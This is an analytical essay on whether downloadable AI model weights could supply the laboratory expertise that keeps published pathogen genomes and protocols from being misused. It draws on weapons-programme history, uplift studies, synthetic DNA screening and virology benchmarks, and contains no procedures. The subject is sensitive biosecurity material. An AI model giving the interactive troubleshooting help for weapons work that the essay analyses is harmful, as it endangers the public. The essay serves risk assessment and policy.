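# AI model weights as a source of the expertise that dangerous files lack

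## The argument that model weights differ from other dangerous files

Public databases hold the genome sequences of many viruses and bacteria that cause disease. Scientists have published laboratory methods for working with some of them, and hacking tools from expert teams have leaked online. Much of this material has been public for years, and too many people have copies for anyone to withdraw it now. Yet few people can do harm with it. A genome sequence does not describe the laboratory work needed to make anything from it, and a leaked hacking tool is mostly useful to people who already understand the systems it targets.

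One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the gap between having such files and being able to use them. Some AI developers let anyone download their models, which are also files that nobody can withdraw once downloaded. According to the argument, a model differs from the other files because a capable one may supply the expertise they lack. If so, publishing a model makes the existing dangerous files easier to use, which publishing another genome does not.

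### Terms

A trained AI model's *weights* are a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone may download. The weights of a *hosted model* stay on the servers of its developer or another provider. People use the model by sending requests to those servers, so the company can monitor use, refuse requests or close accounts. *Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, output filters and account monitoring.

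An *irrecallable file* is digital information that people have copied so widely that no one can withdraw it. Published genomes and the weights of a popular open model are both examples. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button".

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain by practice and that written instructions usually leave out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with guidance from over 100 experts, describes it as practical expertise that usually comes only from hands-on laboratory work. Beginners also lack more mundane knowledge. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) points out that published instructions may omit details or scatter them across several papers, and that even clear instructions often need adjustment by trial and error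 before they work in a different laboratory. In this argument, "expertise" means both practical skill and the ability to fill gaps in written instructions.

*Uplift* is the improvement in what a person can do with an AI model over what the same person could do without it. The baseline is usually the internet, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift, however alarming its answers look. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "uplift studies" among its priorities and describes them as measuring how much a model increases a would-be attacker's capabilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, defines capability uplift differently, as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. This is a property of the system, and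 a system could have a lot of it while giving little uplift, in the first sense, to a person who cannot carry out its advice.

*Novice uplift* is help given to people without training in the field, and *expert uplift* is help given to people who already have it. Companies' safety policies focus on people nearer the novice end. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI both set a threshold at significant uplift to people with some technical training who are pursuing known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's example of such training is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

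### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Missing expertise limits the harm that people can do with other dangerous files.
2. A capable AI model can supply that expertise interactively.
3. Weights, once out, keep that ability available permanently and beyond the developer's control.
4. So a single release or leak can raise the danger of every file that is already public.

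Parts of this argument have been public for some time. In *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, or Nuclear Threats to Public Safety*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration wrote that widely available weights could increase the risk of non-experts using AI models to make or obtain such weapons, because more people can access an open model, and because the model, altered versions of it and instructions for exploiting it can all spread without the developer's knowledge. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a LessWrong forum post, explicitly extends the concern about hosted models to open weights. It begins with Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out that one of its hosted models would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. It then discusses whether an open-weight model of the same ability would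 be bad, and whether people should campaign against releasing one.

Different kinds of evidence bear on each premise, and strong evidence for one of them does little for the rest.

Whether missing expertise is the limit (premise 1) is mostly a historical question. The best evidence is the record of weapons programmes and of groups that failed despite having documents and money, or succeeded without the practised staff they supposedly needed. The importance of tacit knowledge is disputed, and *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) challenges it. This challenge doesn't imply that AI models are safer, because if good written guidance is enough, a model has less to supply and can supply it more easily.

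Experiments are the right test of whether models can supply the expertise (premise 2). A *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score models and sometimes people, gives an idea of what a model knows but cannot show what a person could do with its help. For that, researchers need a *randomised controlled trial*, which randomly assigns people to work with or without the model and compares their results. For cyberattacks, they can also test an *agent*, an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself, so it matters much less whether a beginner can follow advice. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study of biological weapons work could break national security law or treaties, and that publishing its results could be harmful, so researchers often use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. As of February 2026, Bengio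 and colleagues judged the evidence of real-world uplift to be mixed.

The claim about permanence (premise 3) is the least contested of the four, and it rests on how files behave and what has happened to earlier models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, states that developers lose control once weights are published. Weights can also become public without an intentional release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recounts that Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model case by case, and that a week later the weights had leaked onto the public internet. Weights could also be stolen from a company, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.

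Besides the three statements above it, the conclusion (premise 4) requires that people exist who would use the help, that they can get everything else they need, and that the new model adds something to what they already have. The last condition concerns *marginal risk*, researchers' term for the amount by which a release raises the danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Records of misuse and forecasts of expected harm are the relevant evidence. Marginal risk is an awkward measure for files that cannot be recalled, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

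### Help that responds to failure

Much of the argument depends on the word "interactively" in the second premise. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why. Amodei regards biology as the most worrying area of misuse. He is concerned that a model could go beyond "fixed or static knowledge" and guide a person of average knowledge and ability through a complex process that might otherwise go wrong, helping with debugging when it did. He compares this to technical support for someone who cannot repair a computer alone, except that the support would probably last for weeks or months.

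A document's author has to guess in advance where readers will get stuck, and every reader gets the same text. Someone who follows it and gets a bad result cannot ask what the result means, and interpreting bad results is a large part of expertise. A model, by contrast, can suggest a cause when given a description of the failure. Bengio and colleagues add that models can give tailored advice in real time by video and audio.

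Verbal instruction can replace practice only up to a point. Righetti distinguishes three kinds of coaching: filling in missing details, diagnosing failed work and teaching hand movements. In 2025 Righetti said that existing models could do a fair amount of the first two, and that near-future systems might teach fine motor skills.

Amodei also replies to sceptics who, by the essay's account, said in 2023 that all the necessary information was already on Google. He answers that this was never true, because although genomes are freely available, certain key steps and much practical know-how are not. The sceptics then objected that models might offer theory but could not help with the whole process of getting a weapon. In response, Amodei cites Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested substantial uplift in several areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success".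 These are one company's tests of its own models, so they are a reason to look for the same effect in independent trials.

The essay is about AI models in general, and it describes access as people "renting" a powerful AI. Its case for interactive help therefore supports premise 2 but does not address premise 3, which is needed for any conclusion specific to weights. Amodei's first line of defence is for companies to train their models to refuse and to run a second system, a classifier, that detects and blocks dangerous output. The classifier works because Anthropic operates the servers. If an open model is as capable, a person who runs its downloaded weights at home gets the same patient debugging, and no company can notice.

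### A worked example

A genome and the skill to use it are what economists call *complementary inputs*, which are useful only together, so the scarcest one limits the result. *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2007) uses this idea to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others, and compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link.

A simple probability model with invented numbers shows what this means for dangerous files. Suppose that an attempt succeeds only if the person has adequate information, skill and materials, and that the chances of having them are I, S and M respectively. The chance of success is then I × S × M.

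| Case (invented numbers) | Information | Skill | Materials | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.0054 |
| Information becomes perfect | 1 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| An AI model raises skill tenfold | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.054 |
| The same, with materials ten times scarcer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.0054 |

At the start, about one attempt in 185 succeeds. Publishing every remaining document barely changes this, because it raises information only from 0.9 to 1. Raising skill from 0.02 to 0.2 multiplies the chance of success by ten. This is a *risk ratio* of 10, the term used in trials for the success rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. Raising a single input to its maximum of 1 would multiply the chance of success by 1.1 for information, 3.3 for materials and 50 for skill.

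The last row matters because an open release is permanent. A company that discovers misuse of a hosted model can cut the user off, which returns that user's skill to 0.02. After an open release, skill stays at 0.2 or rises. Information already could not be recalled, so materials are the only one of the three inputs that anyone can still restrict, and in this example they must become ten times scarcer to restore the original risk. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is an existing way to restrict materials. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that no US federal rule required this screening, and argued for making it mandatory as a complement to safeguards on models.

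The same arithmetic shows why weights might differ from one more dangerous document. Suppose 100 public files each lead to one attempt with the starting odds above, so the expected number of successes is 0.54. Publishing one more such file raises that to about 0.545, while publishing a model that lifts skill tenfold for all 100 attempts raises it to 5.4. This illustrates premise 4, but an increase that large depends on the model helping with every file. A general-purpose model may teach one field well and another poorly, and tutoring adds little when using a file depends mainly on rare materials.

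The skill factor can itself be thought of as a product. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models work in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the result, and finds that output rises steeply with skill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project has ten steps and that a beginner has a 0.676 chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.676 to the tenth power, or about 0.02. If the beginner could recognise each failure and retry that step once, the chance per step would rise to about 0.895 and the chance for the whole project to about 0.33, more than sixteen times higher. Help with debugging could therefore matter much more than a better set of instructions. The gain disappears where failures stay hidden until the end, or where a second try needs materials that the person does not have.

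### What the example assumes

Righetti has built a real model of this type for attacks by individuals or very small groups. It multiplies six factors: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share who could succeed in the laboratory, the share who could overcome practical and security obstacles outside it, the share who would try, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. AI coaching mainly raises the laboratory factor. Righetti notes that removing one barrier matters less when the others are strong, and the invented figures support this in absolute terms. A tenfold rise in skill multiplies the chance of success by ten in either case, but it adds nearly five percentage points when materials are at 0.3 and only about half a point when they are at 0.03.

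Multiplying the inputs this way assumes that they are independent, which they probably are not. People with laboratory training tend to have access to laboratories. If the invented figures are shares of a population, and the 2% with skill all have materials too, the starting chance is 0.9 × 0.02, or 0.018, more than three times the original figure. If a model then raises the skilled share to 20%, most of the newly skilled will lack materials, and the chance rises to about 0.064. That is a 3.6-fold increase, compared with tenfold if the inputs were independent. Determination also links the inputs. Righetti treats willingness to keep trying as something that improves a person's odds both in the laboratory and outside it. A model may also affect several inputs at once. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems can offer guidance on regulatory obstacles as well as technical ones. In that case,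 the last row of the table understates the risk, because the restriction on materials would itself be weaker against someone with a model.

The example also assumes that no input can substitute for another, so an attempt fails if any of the three is missing, however abundant the other two are. *O-Ring Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on Kremer's economic model, lists a similar assumption among the model's crucial conditions, which is that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that a low-skill worker with a capable AI model sometimes can replace one. Other substitutions are possible without AI, since a rich group can hire skilled people and an expert may manage with poor equipment.

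So the argument depends on which input is scarcest, and that differs from person to person. A tutor is nearly useless to someone who has the skill but lacks the materials. Righetti estimates that about 20% of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could do the laboratory work, and supposes that an effective AI coach would raise that share to 40%. For people with a STEM bachelor's degree, the figures are 1% and 11%. Righetti stipulated the ten-point rise as a threshold to explore its consequences, and no trial had found it. But Righetti also counts roughly 20 million people with such a degree and enough money for the equipment, compared with about 150,000 of the doctorates, so a modest improvement among near-beginners could outweigh a doubling among specialists. When Bengio and colleagues reviewed the field in February 2026, it was still debated whether current models mainly help near-beginners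 or specialists.

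## Evidence from past weapons programmes on skill that documents leave out

Several past weapons programmes struggled despite having documents, money and years to work. They are the main evidence that missing expertise limits harm (premise 1). Some scholars of these programmes attribute much of the trouble to skill that the documents left out. Others reply that the programmes had many problems at once, and that a small group might not need most of what a state needed.

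### Where the idea comes from

*The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the concept of tacit knowledge to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge affects scientists' attempts to repeat each other's work. The biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley retells one of his cases in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire quality so much better than Western ones that Western colleagues suspected them of inventing the numbers. After the Cold War, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method, which involved greasing a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal grease. Although the trick is easy to describe,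 the British team then needed about a year of practice to get the same results.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the historical record and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. They argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". The physics would still be in libraries, but anyone starting again would have to redo some of the inventing.

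They gave a popular account of the same history in The Independent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project first thought the hard part would be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would not be enough of a challenge. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems whose difficulty the physicists had underestimated.

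Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the definitions that MacKenzie and Spinardi use. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, and therefore stored and copied. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be. An AI model trained on enough scattered hints may be able to state knowledge that is tacit only because no one has written it down in one place, but more text will not help if the knowledge cannot be put into words at all.

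### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, divides tacit knowledge into the usual three kinds. *Weak* tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, or that is hard to find. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily experience. *Communal* tacit knowledge is the coordinated expertise of a group.

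*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an early paper on language models, predicted that AI laboratory assistants would do little to lower the barrier of somatic knowledge but could lower the other two barriers. It counted communal knowledge as one of those two because a model can draw on many disciplines at once.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, uses "communal" in a stricter sense, to mean knowledge that a particular team creates by working together. No single member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up. A model with broad training might substitute for an absent specialist, but it cannot supply details of how a given team divided its work and caught its mistakes unless somebody recorded them. The 2023 prediction is therefore more convincing for weak knowledge than for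 communal knowledge.

### Stepnogorsk and other state programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best-known case is the Soviet anthrax weapon, which a Russian institute designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had to produce. The plant received extensive protocols and samples of the agent, yet production took five years. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to the new site took three additional years of experiments and testing, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the plant that was to make a Soviet smallpox weapon also failed until the original designers came to help.

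Stepnogorsk is unusually good evidence for premise 1 because the plant lacked little besides the skill that the documents left out. Both sites belonged to the same state, and the plant had the written instructions and the agent itself. The visitors supplied the missing skill, and a capable model might supply some of it too. The three years of adaptation are a different problem, because nobody at either site knew in advance what would work at Stepnogorsk. A good adviser could shorten that work by suggesting what to try next, but people would still have to test the suggestions.

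Other programmes were slow too. In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes Vector, a Soviet facility that opened in the 1970s with leading virologists on its staff. The virologists spent about five years learning weapons work, even with training from weapons scientists at another facility. Former US weapons scientists told her they needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough about their agents. Equipment alone did not help much. Libya and Iraq both bought centrifuges for enriching uranium. The centrifuges were later found still in their delivery crates because nobody knew how to use them. Some parts were also missing.

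She also asked former weapons scientists whether a terrorist group could make such a weapon. They first said it would be easy. When she asked them to go through the process stage by stage, they kept adding things the group would have to know, and ended up saying it was not so simple. Her questions may have nudged them towards that answer, but their change of mind is a useful warning about expert opinion, since people with a skill easily forget that they once lacked it.

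### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also had a biological weapons programme. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls it the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme uncovered so far. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, controlled about two dozen properties there, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives an estimate of $1 billion for its total wealth. Despite these resources, its biological attacks appear to have harmed no one.

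Much of what outsiders know about the cult's weapons programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the project, stressed practical skill when he presented the findings. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria in a laboratory takes "a hands-on feel". The cult's lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained in a different branch of microbiology.

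The cult's organisation made matters worse. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please the founder, Shoko Asahara. Police pursuit was lax, but occasional police action led the cult to shelve its programmes several times. The cult also lost tacit knowledge when it moved operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons, as Philip Egert notes in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*.

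The same cult succeeded in making a chemical weapon with the same leaders, wealth and need for secrecy, which suggests that bad management cannot fully explain its biological failure. Danzig said that appropriately trained people could follow a recipe in chemical work, which supports the skill explanation. But the 2011 study also found that the equipment and materials for chemical work were easier to get, so the comparison doesn't isolate skill.

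*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* suggests that Endo might have succeeded with an AI laboratory assistant. Bleek's account gives reason to doubt this. He calls the failure "over determined", meaning that if the cult had overcome one obstacle, others would probably have stopped it. An assistant would have had to help with several obstacles, and it could have done little about the police or about leaders who hid bad news. But Bleek also thinks that Aum's often bungling approach mattered as much as the inherent difficulty, and that later groups may be less inept. He worked on the early stages of the research for the 2011 study, so his account is not independent of it.

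### Whether missing skill caused the failures

*Barriers to Bioweapons* compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. It considers three factors inside a programme, such as management style, and five outside it, such as foreign help and political priority. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of eight factors, particularly when the factors influence each other.

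Two of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, Jacques Hymans and Alexander Montgomery, ask how the Soviet programme achieved anything at all if its structure was as bad as the book describes. Montgomery concludes that the programme was not a good test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons. His point also applies to AI, because a badly run programme that gets nothing from a new tool is weak evidence about the tool.

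Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the factors act together and that no single one explains success or failure. South Africa's scientists, for instance, had complete freedom from political and military control, and their director used it for personal gain. This account is reasonable, but it makes the wider record less useful for premise 1 than Stepnogorsk is. If poor management kept knowledge from the people who needed it, a model might get around this by answering them directly, but poor managers might equally waste the model as they wasted their experts.

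Hymans also complains that the book never clearly defines success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points to a footnote that defines an effective weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that definition, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded and the other three failed. Hymans objects that an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people had the wind been different, although the book treats the weapon as unfinished at that date. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that an agent is not yet a weapon. She is right about what an army needs, but Hymans has the stronger argument about harm, because a programme can endanger many people well before it meets its own standard.

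The definition affects other cases too. Hymans says South Africa's programme did what its leaders mainly wanted, which was to supply assassination weapons. The book also leaves out the 1984 poisoning by followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh in Oregon, because the method was crude and the effects were local. Excluding simple attacks will make skill look more important.

### State programmes as a guide to small groups

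Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that organisation and tacit knowledge constrained small state programmes and Aum just as they did large programmes. Secrecy made this worse by restricting the spread of knowledge. Covert programmes separate their teams so that no one knows too much, and they promote people for loyalty. In the Hear This Idea interview, she recounts that Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones and that a dentist ran one of South Africa's facilities.

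Some of this evidence does not apply to one person or a few friends, who have no rival departments and no superior to mislead. They may also aim for much less than a military stockpile. But they have fewer skills between them and nobody to ask. An AI model would give them something to ask. If they had the weights and ran the model on their own computer, they could get help without revealing anything to an outsider, as they would with hosted access. Secrecy would therefore limit their access to knowledge less than it limited Iraq's or Aum's.

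The book's one non-state case, Aum, may be a poor guide to other terrorist groups. In her reply to the reviewers, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that Aum's organisation, resources and stable surroundings made it operate more like a state than most terrorist groups do. She also insists that assessments should begin with what people already know. In the interview, she expects the learning curve to be so steep for a group with no training that the task may be impossible. She expects trained biologists to start much further along, and former weapons scientists further still.

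### Objections to the claim that AI removes the need for skill

In a 2026 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies this history to AI. She has heard similar predictions about new technologies since the 1980s, most recently about DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and thinks people overestimated the importance of information each time.

She argues that novices cannot judge a model's advice. She writes that recent experiments show AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting instructions can contain critical errors that a non-expert would miss. Better models may make fewer errors, so this part of the objection could weaken with time. In the interview, she raises a related but more durable difficulty. When an experiment fails, a beginner may not be able to tell whether the advice was wrong or they carried it out badly, and will then describe the problem badly in the next question to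 the model.

Even perfect instructions, she continues, are still explicit knowledge and do not confer laboratory skill. This is true by MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, since anything a model writes is in words. But the definition doesn't settle how much words can help someone who gets them on demand, in response to a particular failure. The British physicists needed a demonstration and a year of practice, and nobody knows how they would have done with a patient adviser and no visitor. Trials that put beginners in real laboratories, with and without a model, test this more directly than any historical case can.

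Her broadest objection is that most assessments test whether AI could help someone make a dangerous agent, which is only an early stage of a weapons programme. Production, scale-up and delivery each require different skills, and people also have to make the stages fit together. Success at one stage may therefore mean little for the final result.

This objection weakens the argument less if a model helps with every stage of a project than if it helps with only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 0.3 chance of getting through each of five stages. Its overall chance is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24%. Help that raises a single stage to 0.9 triples this, to about 0.7%. Help that raises every stage only to 0.6 multiplies it by 32, to about 7.8%. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that a result for one stage does not show how the whole project would go. But a general-purpose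 model can help with more than one stage, so modest help throughout could matter more than a lot of help at the start. Help throughout would matter much less to a group that did not need the later stages or lacked the materials for them.

### Replies that the skill barrier is lower than it looks

The view that technology can erode tacit knowledge predates chatbots. In a 2014 paper, Revill and Jefferson agreed that debates about bioterrorism often neglect tacit knowledge, but argued that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of it.

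Brent and McKelvey go further and argue that models can put into words much of what a technical project needs to succeed. Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They also cite past efforts to document the steps for producing viruses. They then talked with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for laboratory work with a virus. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, is open-weight, so if they are right, at least some of this ability can no longer be withdrawn.

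The Norwegian case counts against the view that practical skill always requires a teacher. But it is a single case, chosen because the man succeeded, and chemicals behave more predictably than living organisms. The dialogues are evidence of what the models wrote, but they don't establish whether a beginner could have acted on it.

Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, Jia and colleagues argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty, and that this makes the barrier look higher than it is. They rank the skills by how long they take to learn.

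| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom are a real barrier for novices. But they claim that basic skills are not, because training material is widely available, people can become competent within weeks, and many procedures tolerate mistakes. As evidence that ordinary people can learn, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems.

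These numbers show that basic laboratory competence is common, but most of those students had teachers and equipped laboratories, so the figures are weaker evidence about someone working alone. The article's claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills matters more. If it is true, the years in the last row hardly matter, but if it is false, Stepnogorsk is the better guide, because adapting a procedure to a new site took three years there. A public article cannot responsibly present the evidence for such a claim, so outside readers have little way to check it.

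Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio disagree mainly about how much expertise a dangerous project needs, and less about how long that expertise takes to acquire. A model could also shift the boundary between the rows of the table by helping to diagnose failures, which is the help Amodei worries about. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a machine could take over judgements such as whether cells look healthy. Olvera regards tacit knowledge as a real barrier today, but reports that even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected AI-guided laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer.

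### Materials as a separate limit

Skill is of no use without materials, and in biology the sale of synthetic DNA is one of the main places to control them. Many suppliers check customers and compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested these checks with suspect orders for DNA fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus. According to DC Journal, the FBI oversaw the test and 36 of 38 suppliers filled the order, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to an industry screening consortium. The University of Nebraska Medical Center quotes the researchers' conclusion that "nearly all" screening practices in use at the time had failed. In *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the test, called it "surprisingly easy" to obtain the DNA.

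The test covered buying only, and nobody tried to make a virus. Experts also disagree about how large the danger from synthetic DNA is, though Mother Jones' *The DNA of Deadly Pathogens Is Easy to Obtain* found that many of them favour some form of screening. The result is also awkward for premise 1, because if suppliers fill suspect orders, materials are less of a limit than they should be and more of the protection comes from people's lack of skill. A model that supplied the skill would then remove the stronger of the two barriers.

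In January 2026 Amodei noted that no US federal rule required screening. On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report that relays the journal *Science*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must do much of the implementation, and the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy doubts that the institute will have enough money.

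Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening efforts. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US requirements could also lead foreign suppliers to screen, because they want access to the American market. But unless suppliers choose to apply the same checks to everyone, the US policy does not cover people who pay privately, as the novices in the argument about AI are more likely to do. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap with existing legislative text.

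## Tests of biological knowledge and planning at a desk

The history of weapons programmes suggests that missing skill has stopped some projects, but it cannot show whether an AI model would have supplied that skill (premise 2). Most attempts to find out have used questions, written plans and software tasks, which are cheaper and safer than laboratory work. These studies therefore measure only the part of expertise that people can put into words or code.

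### The Virology Capabilities Test

Many biology benchmarks ask for textbook facts that a search engine could also supply. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure whether a model can help when laboratory work goes wrong. According to the AI Frontiers commentary *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 expert virologists helped develop the test's 322 multiple-choice questions. Many questions came from obscure practical problems in the experts' own experiments, and many include an image. The developers also tried to make the answers hard to find online. The test focuses on methods that could be used for legitimate research or misuse, and SecureBio left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

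Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must select all of the true ones and none of the false ones. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, with the internet but without AI models. A virologist could get this score while judging most of the statements correctly. If a question has five statements and the virologist has an independent 74% chance of judging each one correctly, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.74 to the fifth power, or about 22%. On the same assumptions, guessing would give about 3%, and a score of 61% would correspond to judging about 91% of the statements correctly.

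In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model on the test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. AI Frontiers puts it at the 95th percentile and reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, beat 53% of the virologists.

Models have improved a good deal since then. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 52%, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. Of the models SecureBio had tested, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for the model OpenAI released in November, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. The new model did equally well on a revised version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. Both of the new model's scores leave out questions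 it refused to answer, so they measure what the model knows. Someone using the hosted version with its safeguards on would get less of that knowledge.

AI Frontiers treats the VCT as a reasonable proxy for useful ability in virology. It argues that if models give such skills to hundreds of millions of people, the chance of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude. The argument assumes that a person with access to a model that knows virology has the skills of a virologist. In a VCT question, an expert has already decided which observations matter, described them properly and listed the candidate answers. A beginner with a failed experiment has to choose and describe the observations alone, and may miss the detail on which the diagnosis depends.

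Ho and Berg point out that a poor score on a benchmark like the VCT is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a good score is ambiguous. They also consider the VCT much more informative than the other common biology benchmarks, because it targets the practical knowledge that someone working with viruses would need. A model that failed it would be a poor laboratory coach. If current models had failed, that would have been evidence against premise 2. They pass, but the premise still lacks evidence about people.

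### When a benchmark stops being informative

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score so well that they learn little more from testing them on it, but they differ on when that happens. In May 2025 Anthropic described the VCT as saturated because even one of its older models beat the human experts. A month later Ho and Berg wrote that, of three popular biology benchmarks, all but the VCT were largely saturated. Both descriptions are defensible. Anthropic wanted a test that could rule out danger, which a test can't do once models have passed the expert score. But the VCT could still distinguish better models from worse ones, as the later climb to 61% shows.

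Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, examined the problem question by question for RAND, a US research institute. They used item response theory, a statistical method that is common in educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a standard version, a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

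P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is a number that describes how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The information that the question gives about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when P is one half. A question that a model gets right half the time is therefore about 25 times as informative as one that it gets right 99% of the time, if a is the same for both.

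Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks are no longer useful for evaluating current models, although a set of harder tasks still distinguishes between them. Recent gains came mainly on difficult tasks that researchers expect to be relevant to real-world risk. If most questions in a benchmark are easy, the average score barely rises when a model improves on the few that matter, so a flat average is weak evidence that biological ability has stopped growing.

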